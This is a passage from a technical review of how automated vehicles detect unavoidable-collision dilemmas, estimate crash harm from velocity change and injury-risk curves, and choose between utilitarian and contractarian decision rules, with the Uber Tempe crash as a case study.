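Going straight again scores best, this time because of how well the car would be driving in the one case out of ten where there is no collision. The designers could avoid this problem by giving different collisions different penalties, as the 2023 chapter does with valence weights. The 2020 design keeps a single penalty for all collisions and relies on the criteria switch.

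### How the switch works

The software runs through these steps each time it plans:

1. It generates the states that the vehicle could reach within the prediction horizon.
2. It calculates the value of each state.
3. For each state, it sets aside the actions that lead to a collision.
4. If any actions remain, it picks the one with the highest value.
5. If none remain, it passes the colliding actions to a deliberation rule, which compares the expected harm of each.

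The two descriptions of the algorithm differ over the third step. De Moura and colleagues say it discards colliding actions while calculating the values, whereas Evans and colleagues say it keeps them in the calculation and removes them only from the final choice. Evans and colleagues' later description makes more sense, since a state in which every action collides would otherwise have no value. Keeping the colliding actions gives that state a very low value, which steers the vehicle away from it in advance.

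The software switches criteria when it fills in a table with an action for every state the vehicle might reach. One plan can therefore contain actions chosen by the normal criteria for some states and by deliberation for others. The vehicle then carries out the action listed for its current state.

### Carrying a dead end back to earlier states

An action may cause no collision itself but still lead to a state in which every action causes one. De Moura and colleagues handle this by projecting later collisions back to earlier states.

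For example, a car might have three actions. Two hit something within half a second, and the third avoids contact for now but leads to a state where all three actions end in a crash. A test that covered only the next half second would find one safe action and leave the normal driving policy in control. The projection marks the later state as a dilemma, and then marks the current state as one too, since its other two actions also collide. The software copies the harm estimates from the later state to the current one, so the deliberation rule can use them immediately.

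As a formula, with $D$ for the set of dilemma states,

$$s\in D\iff \text{every action from } s \text{ collides or leads to a state in } D$$

Detecting the dilemma earlier gives the vehicle more time to brake. An extra half second of braking at 8 m/s² reduces its speed by 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

This set resembles the inevitable collision states defined in robotics, but the vehicle calculates it from a limited list of actions and over a limited time. If the list has too few actions, the vehicle can detect a dilemma that doesn't exist, and if the horizon is too short, it misses a real one just beyond the last step. The formula also assumes that each action leads to one known state, although in the model each action can lead to two or three. The paper gives no rule for an action that has only a 10% chance of leading to a dead end.

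### Testing duties instead of collisions

Evans and colleagues replace the collision test with the three duties mentioned earlier, to passengers, to other road users and to traffic law. In their example of the duty to traffic law, a straight road with a solid double line, the vehicle must keep out of the opposite lane, keep off the pavement and stay within the speed limit. To detect a collision, the software represents vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and checks whether any of these shapes would overlap.

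The article calls for ethical deliberation when one or more of the duties "are violated across all possible actions". That wording allows two readings, and they give different answers in the article's own example, where a car can hit an oncoming Citroën, a pedestrian or a wall:

| Action | Passengers | Others | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left into the oncoming car | broken | broken | broken |
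| Go straight on into the pedestrian | kept | broken | kept |
| Swerve right into the wall | broken | kept | broken |

The test has to be whether each action breaks at least one duty. All three do here, so deliberation begins. If the test required a single duty that all actions break, it would exclude this scene, which the article presents as a dilemma, because no duty fails in every row.

This version also triggers when the vehicle could avoid a crash by crossing a solid line. The article sensibly requires that the vehicle be able to return to a safe state after breaking a traffic rule. If crossing the line only delays the crash, the software treats that action as a collision too.

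Neither test for switching criteria distinguishes a scrape from a fatal crash. A slow bump against a barrier counts as a collision, and any overlap of rectangles counts as harm. The vehicle takes severity into account only after the switch.

### Other published triggers

*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes a vehicle that looks for a safe manoeuvre whenever it encounters danger. It switches criteria only if it finds none, and then compares the remaining options with the law and with an ethical setting the user chose beforehand. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) presents a fuller version, in which the vehicle recalculates its possible movements at that point instead of reusing the list from the failed search. This takes extra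 time but could be worthwhile, because a search for ways to avoid a crash may concentrate on swerves, while the least harmful crash may come from braking hard in a straight line.

Millan Blanquel and colleagues also describe an earlier framework by Dennis and colleagues, which uses an autonomous aircraft as its example. The aircraft follows ready-made plans until none is available or all have failed, and only then compares new plans by how unethical they are. An aircraft may have minutes to try one plan after another, but a car a second from impact has to act on a prediction that its plans will fail.

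Some triggers test only whether braking can prevent a collision. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned component that overrides the normal driving software when standard braking cannot prevent one, then chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. This trigger will sometimes fire when the next lane is empty and a swerve would prevent the crash.

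A bigger flaw is that the designers block the component from choosing to brake. Braking can make a crash much milder even when it cannot prevent one. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, braking cut the impact speed to about 32 km/h. The experiment also did not test the trigger. All 200 scenarios were written descriptions of unavoidable collisions, so the component never had to detect one.

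*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also uses a braking threshold. According to the definition quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, a collision risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. The vehicle must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. From 50 km/h, a car needs 19.3 metres to stop at 5 m/s² and 12.1 metres at 8 m/s², not counting any delay. If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead, the vehicle must therefore begin an emergency manoeuvre, but full braking still prevents the crash. An emergency under the regulation may or may not become a dilemma situation.

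Engineers also measure danger by time to collision, the time until two road users meet if both continue as predicted. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) finds it informative when one car follows another but much less valid at junctions. It is also a poor trigger for a criteria switch, because it does not show whether the vehicle can still avoid the collision. With the same delay and braking as before, a car that is one second from an obstacle at 10 km/h is 2.8 metres away and needs about 1 metre to stop. At 50 km/h, a car with the same time to collision is 13.9 metres away but needs nearly 15 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent the crash.

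### How far ahead the vehicle can look

In simulations without a forced dilemma, de Moura and colleagues had the vehicle predict two seconds ahead and follow the resulting plan for one second before planning again. The two pedestrians stepped out, and the researchers varied how far away the oncoming car started.

When the oncoming car started 80 metres away, the vehicle pulled out to pass the pedestrians, then had no collision-free action left and drove into the wall beyond the pavement. It had started the manoeuvre without being able to predict how it would end. The oncoming car was travelling at 10 m/s. If the vehicle was travelling at the same speed, the gap between them would have closed by 40 metres during the two-second forecast, leaving them still 40 metres apart.

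A fifth step, which extended the forecast to two and a half seconds, gave the vehicle a path around the pedestrians and back into its lane. It also raised the total computing time from 60.1 to 802.4 seconds. With 15 actions available at each step, the fifth step increased the number of possible action sequences 15-fold, from $15^4=50{,}625$ to $15^5=759{,}375$. Computing time rose only about 13-fold, perhaps because the software does not need to explore what happens after a crash. If computing time kept growing at that rate, six steps would take about three hours.

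Both measured times are far too long for a car that needs a new plan every second. A computer 15 times as fast would let it plan only half a second further ahead.

The shorter horizon also caused a crash in a variant where one pedestrian crossed at an angle and the oncoming car started 40 metres away. The five-step vehicle accelerated and drove onto the pavement to avoid the collision. The four-step vehicle stayed off the pavement, which looked like good behaviour, and crashed. Its forecast reached far enough to include the penalty for mounting the pavement, but not the penalty for the collision.

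Looking further ahead did not solve every problem. With the other car 40 metres away and the pedestrians crossing straight over, a human driver would probably stop and wait. The simulated vehicle only slowed down and kept moving until the way was clear, whether it looked four or five steps ahead. Fixed actions also caused a problem, because above a certain speed, turning left for half a second carried the vehicle so far that this single action created a dilemma.

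De Moura and colleagues suggest making the actions or planning time depend on speed, and planning to the end of a manoeuvre instead of for a fixed number of steps. They also suggest exploring only the most probable next states to save computing time. That would work well in ordinary traffic, but dilemma situations tend to begin with something improbable, such as a pedestrian who suddenly runs, so the search could miss them.

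Evans and colleagues accept that a choice made in one dilemma could lead to another, but they doubt that a vehicle needs to look much past the immediate future, especially if doing so would slow its decisions. This is reasonable once a crash is certain and a fraction of a second away. It is much less convincing for the decision to pull out around the pedestrians, where looking only a short way ahead led to an avoidable crash.

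### When a collision is only probable

Real predictions come with probabilities, which cause a more serious problem for the switch than computing time does. Suppose a car has two actions left. Going straight has a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian. Steering right is certain to cause a mild crash with a barrier.

If an action counts as colliding only when a crash is certain, going straight does not count, because it might avoid a collision. The software therefore does not detect a dilemma. It rules out the barrier, which is a certain collision, and drives at the pedestrian. It would do the same if the barrier stayed in the comparison, because with the scores used earlier, going straight averages $0.6\times(-1000)+0.4\times(-2)\approx-601$ points and the barrier scores −1,000 or lower.

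If hitting the pedestrian has a harm of 100 and crashing into the barrier has a harm of 5, going straight has an expected harm of $0.6\times100=60$, twelve times that of the barrier. The barrier is the less harmful choice whenever the chance of hitting the pedestrian is above 5%, but the "all actions collide" test gets this wrong for every probability between 5% and 100%. Goodall's car on the bridge faces a similar choice, because it might be able to squeeze past the bus.

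A threshold, the obvious fix, can still leave the car choosing the action with the greater expected harm. Suppose an action counts as colliding if its chance of a crash is above 50%. In the example, the car would then switch criteria and choose the barrier. But if the chance of hitting the pedestrian were 40%, the car would keep its normal driving policy and go straight on, although the expected harm would still be eight times that of hitting the barrier.

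To catch every such case, the threshold must be no higher than the harm of the milder crash divided by the harm of the worse one, which is 5% here. If the alternative to hitting the pedestrian were a scratched bumper with a harm of 0.1, the limit would be 0.1%. Designers therefore have to estimate the harms before they can choose the threshold, although the switch was meant to postpone that comparison until the vehicle had detected a dilemma. As the threshold approaches zero, the vehicle will treat more and more ordinary driving as a dilemma, because even careful braking on a busy street carries a small risk of a crash.

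The algorithms in the two 2020 papers largely avoid this difficulty because they assume that the vehicle knows everyone's exact position. But steering errors in De Moura and colleagues' model still raise it. They define a dilemma as a state in which every action causes an accident, but each action in their model has three possible outcomes, and it may cause an accident in only one of them.

A threshold also requires a reliable estimate of the probability of a collision. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) considers several possible paths for each road user and multiplies the probabilities of any two paths that collide. If there is a 30% chance that a pedestrian steps out and an 80% chance that the car is on the path that would hit her, the chance of that crash is 24%. The method counts a later crash only in the remaining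 76% of cases. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two road users move independently, but pedestrians often stop or run because they have noticed a car, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Adding up risk over time is difficult too. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability for Automotive Applications* (2017) criticises the shortcut of using the highest probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole period. Suppose the risk of first contact is 10% in each of four half-second steps. The shortcut gives 10%, but the chance of a crash at some point in the two seconds is 40%, because first contact can happen only once and the four risks can therefore be added. With a threshold of 25%, the correct total would trigger the switch from the normal driving policy, but the shortcut would not. The paper's method adds up an upper limit on the risk at each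 moment. It can overstate the total but should not understate it, so it reduces missed dilemmas but causes more false alarms.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if real dilemmas are rare. Suppose a vehicle runs the test once a second and wrongly reports a dilemma once in 100,000 tests. It would raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving. If a real dilemma arose once in 10,000 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be about 360 false alarms for each real one.

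The harm from a false alarm depends on what the vehicle does next. If it brakes hard, it will probably cause discomfort or a collision from behind. If it steers into a barrier to spare a pedestrian who was never going to step out, it causes an unnecessary crash. It would make sense to require much stronger evidence for steering into something than for braking. Rules for simpler systems already address false alarms. An amendment to the UN rules on emergency braking, reproduced by MarkLines, requires designers to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision.

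Too much protection against false alarms can be deadly, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms that Uber's experimental driving system was active at the time.

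According to Fortune (2018), the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the car was in autonomous mode, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the system could not alert her.

Uber's software also had a feature called "action suppression", which engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it took effect when the car was about a second from Herzberg and could no longer avoid her. Insurance Journal (2019) noted from the NTSB documents that the car was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software did change its behaviour when it calculated that a crash was unavoidable, but it wrongly held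 back hard braking that could still have made the impact less severe. For example, a car that is one second from impact at 60 km/h and starts to brake at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds hits at about 29 km/h.

### Flickering between criteria

The Tempe crash also shows how a vehicle can miss a coming collision when its assessment keeps changing. The software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. According to IEEE Spectrum, it treated her as a new object with each change and lost the record of her movement, so it could not work out that she was heading into the car's path.

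A criteria switch with a fixed threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a pedestrian's estimated chance of being hit goes from 52% to 48% and back as new sensor data arrive. The vehicle starts to steer towards the barrier at 52%, then returns to the normal driving policy and steers back towards its lane at 48%. At 50 km/h, it covers about 7 metres every half second. A few reversals could use up the remaining space, and the vehicle might hit the pedestrian having braked less than it would have under either set of criteria alone.

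Smoothing the estimate over time would help. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) describes a method that combines several measures of risk and filters them over a time window. The method detected every risky lane change in its motorway tests. However, smoothing adds delay, because an average over the past half second responds slowly to a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

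Designers could also use two thresholds so that small fluctuations have no effect, for instance switching to the harm comparison at 60% and back to the normal driving policy only below 30%. Or the vehicle could stick to its choice once it has switched, but then it would still hit the barrier even if the pedestrian jumped out of the way in time.

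## How can the vehicle estimate the harm of each possible crash?

To compare crashes, the vehicle needs a numerical estimate of how badly each one would hurt each person. It has little information about who is in the other car and no time for a detailed crash simulation. The AVEthics researchers therefore based their estimate on speeds, directions and approximate masses.

### From closing speed to velocity change

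Two cars that meet head-on at 8 m/s each have a closing speed of 16 m/s, whatever they weigh. Velocity change, which is how much one vehicle's velocity changes in the crash, is larger for the lighter vehicle. Velocity change predicts injuries to car occupants better than the speed before impact does. Papers on this subject use Δv for both closing speed and velocity change, which has caused at least one error described below.

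To get the velocity change, de Moura and colleagues treat the two vehicles as points that stick together on impact. The total momentum of vehicles $k$ and $l$ stays the same, which gives their shared velocity $v_f$ after the crash:

$$m_k v_k+m_l v_l=(m_k+m_l)\,v_f$$

Rearranging this shows how velocity change depends on closing speed:

$$\|v_f-v_k\|=\frac{m_l}{m_k+m_l}\,\|v_l-v_k\|$$

In their simulation, the automated vehicle weighs 2,185 kg with one person inside and the oncoming car weighs 1,145 kg. If they meet head-on at 8 m/s (29 km/h) each, the shared velocity is

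$$v_f=\frac{2185\times8-1145\times8}{2185+1145}\approx2.5\ \text{m/s}$$

The automated vehicle slows from 8 to 2.5 m/s, a velocity change of 5.5 m/s. The oncoming car goes from 8 m/s in one direction to 2.5 m/s in the other, a change of 10.5 m/s. Its occupants undergo almost twice the velocity change because their car is lighter.

For a collision with a pedestrian, the researchers assume that the vehicle does not slow down and that the pedestrian reaches the vehicle's speed. A standing pedestrian hit at 8 m/s therefore has a velocity change of 8 m/s, and the passengers have none. For an 80 kg pedestrian, the momentum equation would give changes of 7.7 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.3 m/s for the vehicle, so the assumption reduces accuracy only slightly.

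### From velocity change to expected harm

The harm to road user $k$ is the velocity change multiplied by a vulnerability constant:

$$h_k=c_{vul}\,\|v_f-v_k\|,\qquad c_{vul}=\frac{1}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a severe injury. Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 for no injury to 6 for an injury that is currently untreatable. A person's MAIS is the highest grade among their injuries, and MAIS3+ means at least one injury of grade 3 or above. The constant is 1 when $P$ is 0, 1.11 when $P$ is 10%, and 2 when $P$ is 50%.

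Evans and colleagues treat a crash as severe when the velocity change exceeds these thresholds:

| Person and type of impact | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Car occupant, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Car occupant, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Car occupant, near side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Car occupant, far side | 6.39 | 23 |

The near side is the driver's side, where the car body gives the driver little protection. The threshold is highest for rear impacts because the car usually has a large empty space that can crumple behind the driver.

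The harm figures in the worked examples match a constant of 1 below the threshold and 1.11 above it. In the head-on crash calculated above, the harm is therefore 5.5 for the automated vehicle's passengers and $1.11\times10.5\approx11.7$ for the oncoming car's occupants. The harm to the pedestrian hit at 8 m/s is 8.9.

The last step allows for uncertainty about where an action will lead:

$$h_k^{exp}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h_k(s,a,s')$$

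Suppose that going straight on has an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 10% chance of hitting the oncoming car and a 10% chance of hitting a wall, all at 8 m/s. The pedestrian's expected harm is $0.8\times8.9\approx7.1$, and that of the oncoming car's occupants is $0.1\times11.7\approx1.2$. The vehicle's own passengers would suffer a harm of 5.5 if it hit the car and 8.9 if it hit the wall, so their expected harm is $0.1\times5.5+0.1\times8.9\approx1.4$. The vehicle then needs a further rule to combine these separate figures.

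### Where the thresholds come from

The four thresholds for car occupants come from *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016). According to an earlier version of that work, *Proposed vehicle impact speed* (2015), the thresholds are based on US crash records from 2002 to 2012. The records cover belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, in crashes that involved no rollover or second impact and were severe enough for the car to need towing.

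Each car threshold is the velocity change at which about 10% of comparable people in similar crashes would have a severe or fatal injury (MAIS3+). The 10% figure is a convention and does not separate safe crashes from dangerous ones. Jurewicz and colleagues chose it because it would be a substantial improvement on current safety. They would rather rank designs by risk than sort them by whether they exceed 10%. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) sets a stricter goal, that no remaining collision should cause a life-changing injury.

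The pedestrian threshold has a weaker basis. It comes from Kröyer's *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?* (2015), which found that severe injuries are rare where traffic averages less than 25 km/h. This is the speed of traffic at the site, and a driver who brakes hits the pedestrian at a lower speed. Kröyer also used a stricter definition of severe injury that excludes a single grade 3 injury. Even so, studies of actual impact speed put the 10% point close to 25 km/h.

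### A mix-up that changes the decision

The thresholds for car occupants apply to the velocity change of their own car, but Evans and colleagues compare them with the closing speed when testing whether a crash is severe. In one version of their scene with the oncoming Citroën, the pedestrian and the wall, the vehicle travels at 7.5 m/s and follows a rule to protect the pedestrian first, unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk.

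The closing speed with the oncoming car is 14.87 m/s, well above the threshold of 7.78 m/s, so the rule excludes that crash and the vehicle hits the wall. But the passengers' own velocity change in the crash with the car is only 5.1 m/s, so both crashes would be permissible if the rule correctly compared velocity change with the threshold. The pedestrian's expected harm is 0.56 in each crash, and the rule breaks ties in favour of the vehicle's passengers, whose expected harm is 4.08 with the car and 4.86 with the wall. The vehicle would therefore hit the oncoming car, whose occupants would have a harm of 10.85, instead of the wall, which has nobody behind it.

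### What the measure leaves out

The measure reflects the number of people in each vehicle only through their weight, so adding occupants can make a crash look milder. If the oncoming car in the head-on example carries five people instead of one, it weighs 1,465 kg and its velocity change falls from 10.5 to 9.6 m/s, even though the crash endangers four more people.

It also ignores age and vehicle shape, which matter a great deal for pedestrians. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes and published a formula for the probability of MAIS3+:

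$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\quad z=-0.460+0.091x_1+0.039x_2-0.119x_3+0.029x_4+0.002x_1x_2$$

The inputs are impact speed in km/h ($x_1$), the height of the bonnet's front edge in cm ($x_2$), sex ($x_3$, 1 for male and 0 for female) and age in years ($x_4$). Before using the formula, one subtracts the sample average from each input (42.79, 85.25, 0.59 and 42.42, respectively). For a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h by an ordinary car with a bonnet edge 75 cm high, the formula gives a risk of 17% at age 25 and 47% at age 75. At 56 km/h, the risk to a pedestrian of average age is 52% with the same car and about 90% with a typical pickup.

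A manufacturer can program each vehicle with the right curve for its bonnet height. Age is harder to account for, because the vehicle would have to estimate it from a camera image. The study also excluded everyone under 16, so its formula may not fit children.

The car thresholds also assume that everyone wears a seat belt, which a vehicle can check for its own passengers but not for people in other cars.

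The measure covers only the first impact. In the head-on example, the two cars are still moving at 2.5 m/s afterwards and could hit someone else. Tall vehicles are more likely to throw a pedestrian forward and then run over them. A planner could simulate what happens after the first impact, but it would need to predict how the vehicles rotate and rebound. A model that treats vehicles as points cannot predict this.

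Assuming that the passengers' harm is always zero when the vehicle hits a pedestrian is nearly right for the impact itself, but it leaves out what might follow, such as the vehicle hitting something else. It also means that a rule based only on passengers' harm will favour hitting the pedestrian.

A bigger problem is that the vulnerability constant hardly reflects how vulnerable each person is. In another worked example from Evans and colleagues, the harm is 15.71 for a pedestrian hit at 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) and 15.80 for passengers who hit a wall at almost the same speed. Yet the pedestrian's risk of severe injury is about 43% by Monfort and Mueller's formula, while a recent study described below puts the risk for belted occupants of a modern car under 10%.

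Harm also rises almost in proportion to speed, while the risk of severe injury rises faster over much of the speed range. Suppose one action is certain to hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h, and another has a 50% chance of hitting them at 60 km/h and otherwise misses. Both have an expected harm of 9.3, but the second action is about twice as likely to cause a severe injury (29% versus 15%).

### Injury models trained on crash records

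A vehicle could avoid both problems by using the probability of severe injury as the measure of harm. This would take almost no computing time, since the pedestrian formula needs only a few multiplications and one exponential. Predicting which collisions could happen seems to take far longer, since de Moura and colleagues' planner needed a minute or more.

The available data limit these estimates. Monfort and Mueller estimate from only 202 crashes that an extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of severe injury by 2.0 to 3.4 (95% confidence interval). NHTSA warns that its injury curves for car occupants come from a sample that overrepresents severe crashes, and that many records lack the velocity change. Evans and colleagues add that most detailed data on crash severity are in private databases.

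Published curves agree fairly well for pedestrians but not for people in cars. These are the impact speeds at which they put the risk of severe injury at 10%, including figures from the car-safety company Autoliv and from *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024):

| Source | Pedestrian (km/h) | Head-on, each car (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
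| Jurewicz and colleagues | 20 | 30 |
| Monfort and Mueller | 24 | – |
| Autoliv | 25 | 55 |
| Lubbe and colleagues | – | 70–75 |

When two equal cars meet head-on at the same speed, each car's velocity change equals its impact speed, so the last column can be compared with the frontal threshold of 28 km/h. The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest.

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different crashes. The lowest figure describes crashes that required a tow truck. Lubbe and colleagues used German records of 2,235 belted occupants, excluded cars with poor crash ratings, and added an estimate of the crashes without injuries, which the German records omit. Their approach suits a planner better because the planner must estimate harm before it is clear whether the crash will injure anyone or require a tow truck. But the results depend heavily on the added estimate.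 Without it, the speed at which injury risk reached 10% in near-side crashes doubled to 140 km/h. Only 12 of the 441 people in near-side crashes and 7 of the 358 in far-side crashes had a severe injury on record.

### Planners that try to soften the crash

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a steering system that chooses whether a car hits a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The car brakes in either case, and the system predicts its speed at impact. A car that starts braking 10 metres away at 20 m/s and slows at 5 m/s² hits at 17.3 m/s.

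For pedestrians, the system bases severity on that speed. For passengers, it predicts how far the front of the car will crumple, and it treats anything beyond 0.59 metres as high risk because the damage reaches the cabin. The data came from a detailed computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, but the system treats the car as a mass on a spring so that it can run in real time. In a model of this kind, the crumpling grows with speed and with the square root of mass, so two passengers weighing 160 kg in total increase it by about 6%.

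This design handles two of the omissions above by counting the people in each group and using a separate scale for crashes into a barrier. Jurewicz and colleagues found no simple link between speed and injury for crashes into barriers and narrow roadside objects, whereas Evans and colleagues apply the car-to-car threshold to a wall. However, the design keeps pedestrian age and vehicle type fixed. It also uses fuzzy logic to put crumpling and pedestrian impact speed on a common scale, so the designers must decide how much crumpling is as bad as a given impact on a pedestrian.

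Other planners measure severity by the speed remaining at impact. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, with different speeds, warning times and road grip. Manoeuvres that included steering avoided 81% of the collisions and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h.

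An average like this can hide severe crashes. If it includes avoided collisions as 0 km/h, the remaining 19% happened at about 47 km/h on average. Impact speed also doesn't reflect what the vehicle hits, so a planner that minimised it would hit a pedestrian at 20 km/h rather than the back of a parked car at 30 km/h.

### How accurate does the estimate need to be?

The vehicle only has to rank its options correctly, so an error matters only if it changes their order. For a car with a 75 cm bonnet edge and a pedestrian of average age, the formula from Monfort and Mueller gives these risks of severe injury:

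| Impact speed (km/h) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 8% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 59% |

In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, braking at 8 m/s² cut the impact speed to 32 km/h, where the risk is 16%. Suppose the car could instead swerve and hit a second pedestrian at 35 km/h, where the risk is 20%. Braking in a straight line is then the better choice. But if the road ahead is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the first pedestrian at 37 km/h, where the risk is 22%, and swerving becomes the better choice.

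If the whole road is wet, both impact speeds rise. With an extra 5 km/h on each, the risks are 22% and 26%, and braking straight ahead is still better. An error that affects both options in the same way therefore distorts the comparison much less than an error that affects only one.

When two options are this close, choosing the wrong one adds only a few percentage points of risk. Mispredicting the angle of impact can cause errors of a similar size. Jurewicz and colleagues calculate that a 10-degree change in angle alters the risk in a near-side crash by about 30%, so with a 10-degree error, a predicted risk of 10% could be 7% or 13%.

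Misidentifying what the vehicle will hit can be much more serious. Suppose it can hit either a pedestrian at 30 km/h or an object at 45 km/h that is probably a rubbish bin. If the object is a bin, hitting it is unlikely to hurt anyone. If it is a person, their risk of severe injury is 33%, compared with 15% for the pedestrian. Hitting the object is less harmful only if the chance that it is a person is below 44%.

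At 45%, the object is still more likely to be a bin, so software that acts on the most likely label would hit it, while software that uses the probabilities would hit the pedestrian instead. The changing labels in the Tempe crash show how unreliable a single label can be.

The weight of an oncoming car can also reverse the ranking. In the head-on example, the passengers' velocity changed by 5.5 m/s, so hitting the car looks better for them than hitting a wall at 7 m/s. But if the oncoming car weighs more than about 1,700 kg, their velocity change exceeds 7 m/s and the wall is better. Camera images may not distinguish a light car from a heavy electric one of the same size.

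Even with perfect sensors, a vehicle would still face conflicting injury curves. Suppose it must choose between hitting a pedestrian at 25 km/h, with a risk of about 11%, and a head-on crash in which the passengers' velocity changes by 45 km/h. The passengers' risk is well above 11% according to figures from Jurewicz and colleagues, but well below 11% according to those from Lubbe and colleagues. Whether the passengers or the pedestrian would face the greater risk therefore depends on which figures the vehicle uses.

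Some rankings hold despite all these errors. Suppose the vehicle can hit either a pedestrian or the back of a stationary car of equal weight, in both cases at 50 km/h. The pedestrian's risk is 41%. Each car's velocity change is 25 km/h, below both the frontal threshold of 28 km/h and the rear threshold of 38 km/h, so each occupant's risk is under 10% even on the stricter curves. With one person in each car, the two risks total less than 20%.

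If the vehicle would actually hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h, the risk is still 26%. If the stationary car weighs only half as much as the vehicle, its velocity change is 33 km/h, still below the rear threshold. Hitting the car remains the less harmful choice unless several people are inside it. With four people in the stationary car and one in the vehicle, the strict curves show only that the combined risk is below 50%, which is no longer enough to determine which crash is less harmful.

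## Should it minimise total harm, protect the worst-off or spread the harm?

Once the vehicle has calculated each person's expected harm under each action, it needs a rule for choosing an action. De Moura and colleagues tested three rules and recommended none of them. The utilitarian rule minimises total harm, the contractarian rule protects whoever would suffer most, and the egalitarian rule favours actions that spread the harm evenly.

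These rules can give three different answers. Suppose a vehicle has three actions left, with these invented harms:

| Action | Passengers | Pedestrian | Other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The utilitarian rule selects A, the contractarian rule B and the egalitarian rule C, although C is worse than B for everyone.

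### Minimising the total

The utilitarian rule adds up the expected harms $h_i$ of all road users and selects the action with the smallest sum:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_i h_i(a)$$

The rule of minimising total harm comes from John Stuart Mill's principle that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness, counting everyone's happiness. Since every action in a dilemma causes harm, the rule is to choose the one that causes the least.

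Goodall proposed a similar approach in 2014 as a first stage for automated vehicles. The software would reward behaviour that minimises overall damage, within widely accepted priorities: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. It would use a separate safety measure to choose between actions that cause similar injuries.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the total risk by the number of road users. This does not affect the ranking of actions, because the number is the same for each. The paper cites evidence that most road users prefer this principle.

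The best argument for the rule is that it gives people the lowest expected harm before they know which role they will have in a crash. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people in the example has an expected harm of 3.7 under A, 6.3 under B and 7.5 under C. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning against the philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired the contractarian rule.

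The usual objection is that the pedestrian in A suffers almost all the harm so that the others escape it. Evans and colleagues write in their 2023 chapter that in some situations this can look "almost as targeting a specific road user to save all others".

The rule also depends heavily on how the vehicle measures harm. If it uses velocity change, several harmless jolts can outweigh one serious injury. Five people who each undergo a velocity change of 1.5 m/s, about 5 km/h, have a total harm of 7.5. A pedestrian hit at 6.5 m/s counts as only 6.5, so under this rule the vehicle would hit the pedestrian, who would have about a 10% risk of severe injury. Measuring harm by the probability of severe injury would largely solve this problem.

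### Protecting the worst-off

Rawls asked what principles people would accept if they did not know their own position in society. He concluded that they would demand equal basic liberties and allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. De Moura and colleagues take this to mean that the vehicle must not single anyone out for harm, and may distribute harm unequally only if this helps whoever is worst off.

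Their rule has two steps. It first finds the action $a_{int}$ with the most equal harms, which is the one with the lowest standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$a_{int}=\arg\min_a\sigma(a)$$

It then looks for an action that reduces the largest harm without leaving anyone worse off than under $a_{int}$:

$$\min_a\max_i h_i(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_j(a)\le h_j(a_{int})\ \text{for every } j$$

In the example, the first step selects C. The second step moves to B, which lowers the largest harm from 7.5 to 7 and leaves everyone better off. It cannot move to A, because the pedestrian's harm would rise to 9.

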